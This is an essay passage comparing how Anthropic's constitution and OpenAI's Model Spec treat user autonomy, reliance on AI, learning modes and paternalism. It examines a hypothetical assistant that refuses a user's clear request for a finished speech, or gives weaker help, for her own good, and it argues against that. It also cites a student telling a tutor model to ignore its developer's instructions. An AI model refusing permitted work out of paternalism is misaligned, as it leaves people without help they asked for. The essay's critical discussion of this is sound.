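Two of the largest AI developers publish detailed guidance on how their models should treat users' wishes. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the values and behavior the company wants its Claude models to have.

The document accepts reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection." Its example is someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

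Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It can voice a concern about a request, but should then do what the person wants. It should consider their long-term well-being without being paternalistic, avoid assuming too much about what they "really" want, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. In an example close to the wedding speech, someone who asks Claude to improve an essay's flow probably doesn't want radical changes, so rewriting the content would go too far.

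OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on a ranking of instructions. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then instructions from the developer who built the product, then the user's. Guidelines come last, and a user can override them just by implying a different preference. OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at this last level, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

The Spec tells models to assume that people have a weak preference for "self-actualization," among other things, unless there is evidence to the contrary. OpenAI calls this assumption a default that must never override higher-ranked instructions, even though it might seem to favor teaching people over doing things for them. The company also says a model should refuse a request only if the ranking requires it. A model may politely push back if a request seems to go against the user's interests, but should respect the user's final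 decision. These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, including new guidance about teenagers and some small edits, but mention no change to these rules.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." Anthropic gives its models somewhat more room for judgment, since Claude may infer that a person's reliance isn't good for them even if they haven't said so. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

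The documents are most alike on conflicts between a user and the business that provides the assistant. In OpenAI's example, a ninth-grade algebra student is using a tutoring app whose developer has told the model to give only hints. The student tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep guiding the student toward the solution, because the developer outranks the user.

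Claude would probably have to do the same, since Anthropic's document generally favors the business in such conflicts. The exceptions include cases where this would mean actively harming users or deceiving them in ways that damage their interests. Claude should still be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. OpenAI's sample reply invites the student to solve the problem together, without mentioning that the tutor won't give the answer. Saying so would be fairer, particularly to an adult who chose the app without knowing about the restriction.

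Neither document offers much protection to an employee who wants to keep a task. Anthropic forbids businesses from turning Claude against users' basic interests, but automating work an employee enjoys at her employer's request probably doesn't count. OpenAI gives developers broad freedom partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose out to competitors. That argument works for a student who can switch to another app, but it is much weaker for an employee whose company chose the software.

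### Letting people say that they want to learn

The simplest way to find out whether someone wants to learn from a task is to give them a way to say so. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks questions and gives hints, and users can turn it on and off. The following month, Anthropic gave its programming tool, Claude Code, a learning style that leaves some code for the user to write.

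These modes avoid most problems of inference because the assistant doesn't have to guess from a spreadsheet or a half-finished essay whether someone wants to be taught. They may also protect learning, as the hint-giving tutor largely did in Bastani and colleagues' experiment.

There is little public evidence of how many people use these modes, and a low number would be hard to interpret because many people who want to learn may never open the menu. We couldn't learn much about enjoyment even from high use, because a keen cook or a woman writing about her brother may want to do the work without wanting any lessons. A mode that covers a whole conversation is also too broad for someone who wants to write the stories themselves and hand over the thank-yous.

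A learning mode is also easiest to abandon when it is most useful. Suppose a man learning statistics tells his assistant to give him only hints, then demands the answer an hour later. Under OpenAI's ranking, the assistant normally follows the newer of two instructions from the same person, so he gets the answer. He wouldn't get it if a teacher had set the same rule through a tutoring app.

His later request may be better informed than the wish he expressed when he was calm, because he may have worked hard for an hour and learned all he can from the problem. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to remind him once of what he said at seven, and give him the answer if he still wants it. He could also decide this in advance by telling the assistant to refuse until nine, however much he complains. Refusing at eight would then be following his own plan, though he should still be able to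 cancel it.

### The paternalism objection

Suppose the woman asks for a finished speech, and her assistant gives her an outline and some encouragement instead because it predicts she will be glad to have written the speech herself. The obvious objection is that this is paternalistic, because the assistant has put its own judgment about her evenings, her brother and her abilities above hers.

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do something. The assistant isn't forcing her, since she can write the speech alone or use another program. But she asked it for a speech, and it is refusing only for her own good. She would be right to resent a human secretary who refused for that reason.

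The objection holds even if the assistant is right about her, but the likelihood of error makes it stronger. The assistant relies mainly on evidence about other people and doesn't know what else she has to do this week. A mistaken rule in a widely used system would also affect far more people at once than a bossy secretary in one office could.

A defender of the assistant can reply that it is trying to do what she would endorse on reflection, not imposing its own judgment, and that her request is only one piece of evidence of what she would endorse. She may be asking for a finished speech only because she wrongly expects to hate writing it. If she would thank the assistant in a year, it seems odd to say it has overruled her.

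This reply is convincing when the person has already done some of the reflecting. If a student has said she wants to learn to solve equations, an assistant that silently solves them all serves her badly by a standard she set herself, even if she asked for each answer.

Without such a statement, the reply has a serious weakness, because what she would endorse may depend on what the assistant does. She may look back on the evenings she spent writing the speech as some of the best of the year, but she may be just as glad if the assistant writes it and she spends those evenings with her brother. If she would approve of either choice afterward, the assistant can't use her future approval to choose between them, and the best remaining guide is what she wants now.

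On reflection, she might agree that she sometimes makes bad decisions about her time and still not want software that overrules her whenever it predicts she will be grateful. An assistant that takes reflective endorsement seriously has to consider whether she would endorse being overruled, as well as whether she would like the result. Most people would probably accept a brief suggestion much more readily than a refusal.

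The two positions differ little in practice, as a clear request shows. Suppose she writes, "Please write the whole speech. I've thought about doing it myself and I'd rather spend the time with my family." The objection to paternalism supports writing it. So does reflective endorsement, because she has considered the alternative and the assistant has no better evidence of what she would conclude. The assistant can mark a place where she might add a story of her own, but it shouldn't write a worse speech in the hope that she will take over. Askell and Carlsmith reject giving someone lower-quality help while implying that it is the best the model can do.

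Most clear requests don't come with an explanation, and people shouldn't need to give one to get what they ask for. If someone writes only "Write me a five-minute speech for my brother's wedding," the assistant should write it. Because they might enjoy writing it themselves, the assistant could add at most one sentence offering to help them write their own version.

The original request, "help me with my speech for my brother's wedding," is different because she hasn't asked for a finished speech. An assistant that starts by asking a question or offering two possible endings isn't withholding anything she requested, so the paternalism objection hardly applies. Considering what she would endorse is useful here because the assistant has to choose between two reasonable readings of her words. OpenAI recommends that in unclear cases the assistant make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and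 ask a question if necessary.

An assistant with strong views about what is good for people may find ambiguity in requests that are clear. For example, it may take "Write me a speech" to mean "help me become a better writer." If the assistant asks and the user says she wants the whole speech written, it has no further reason to hold back.
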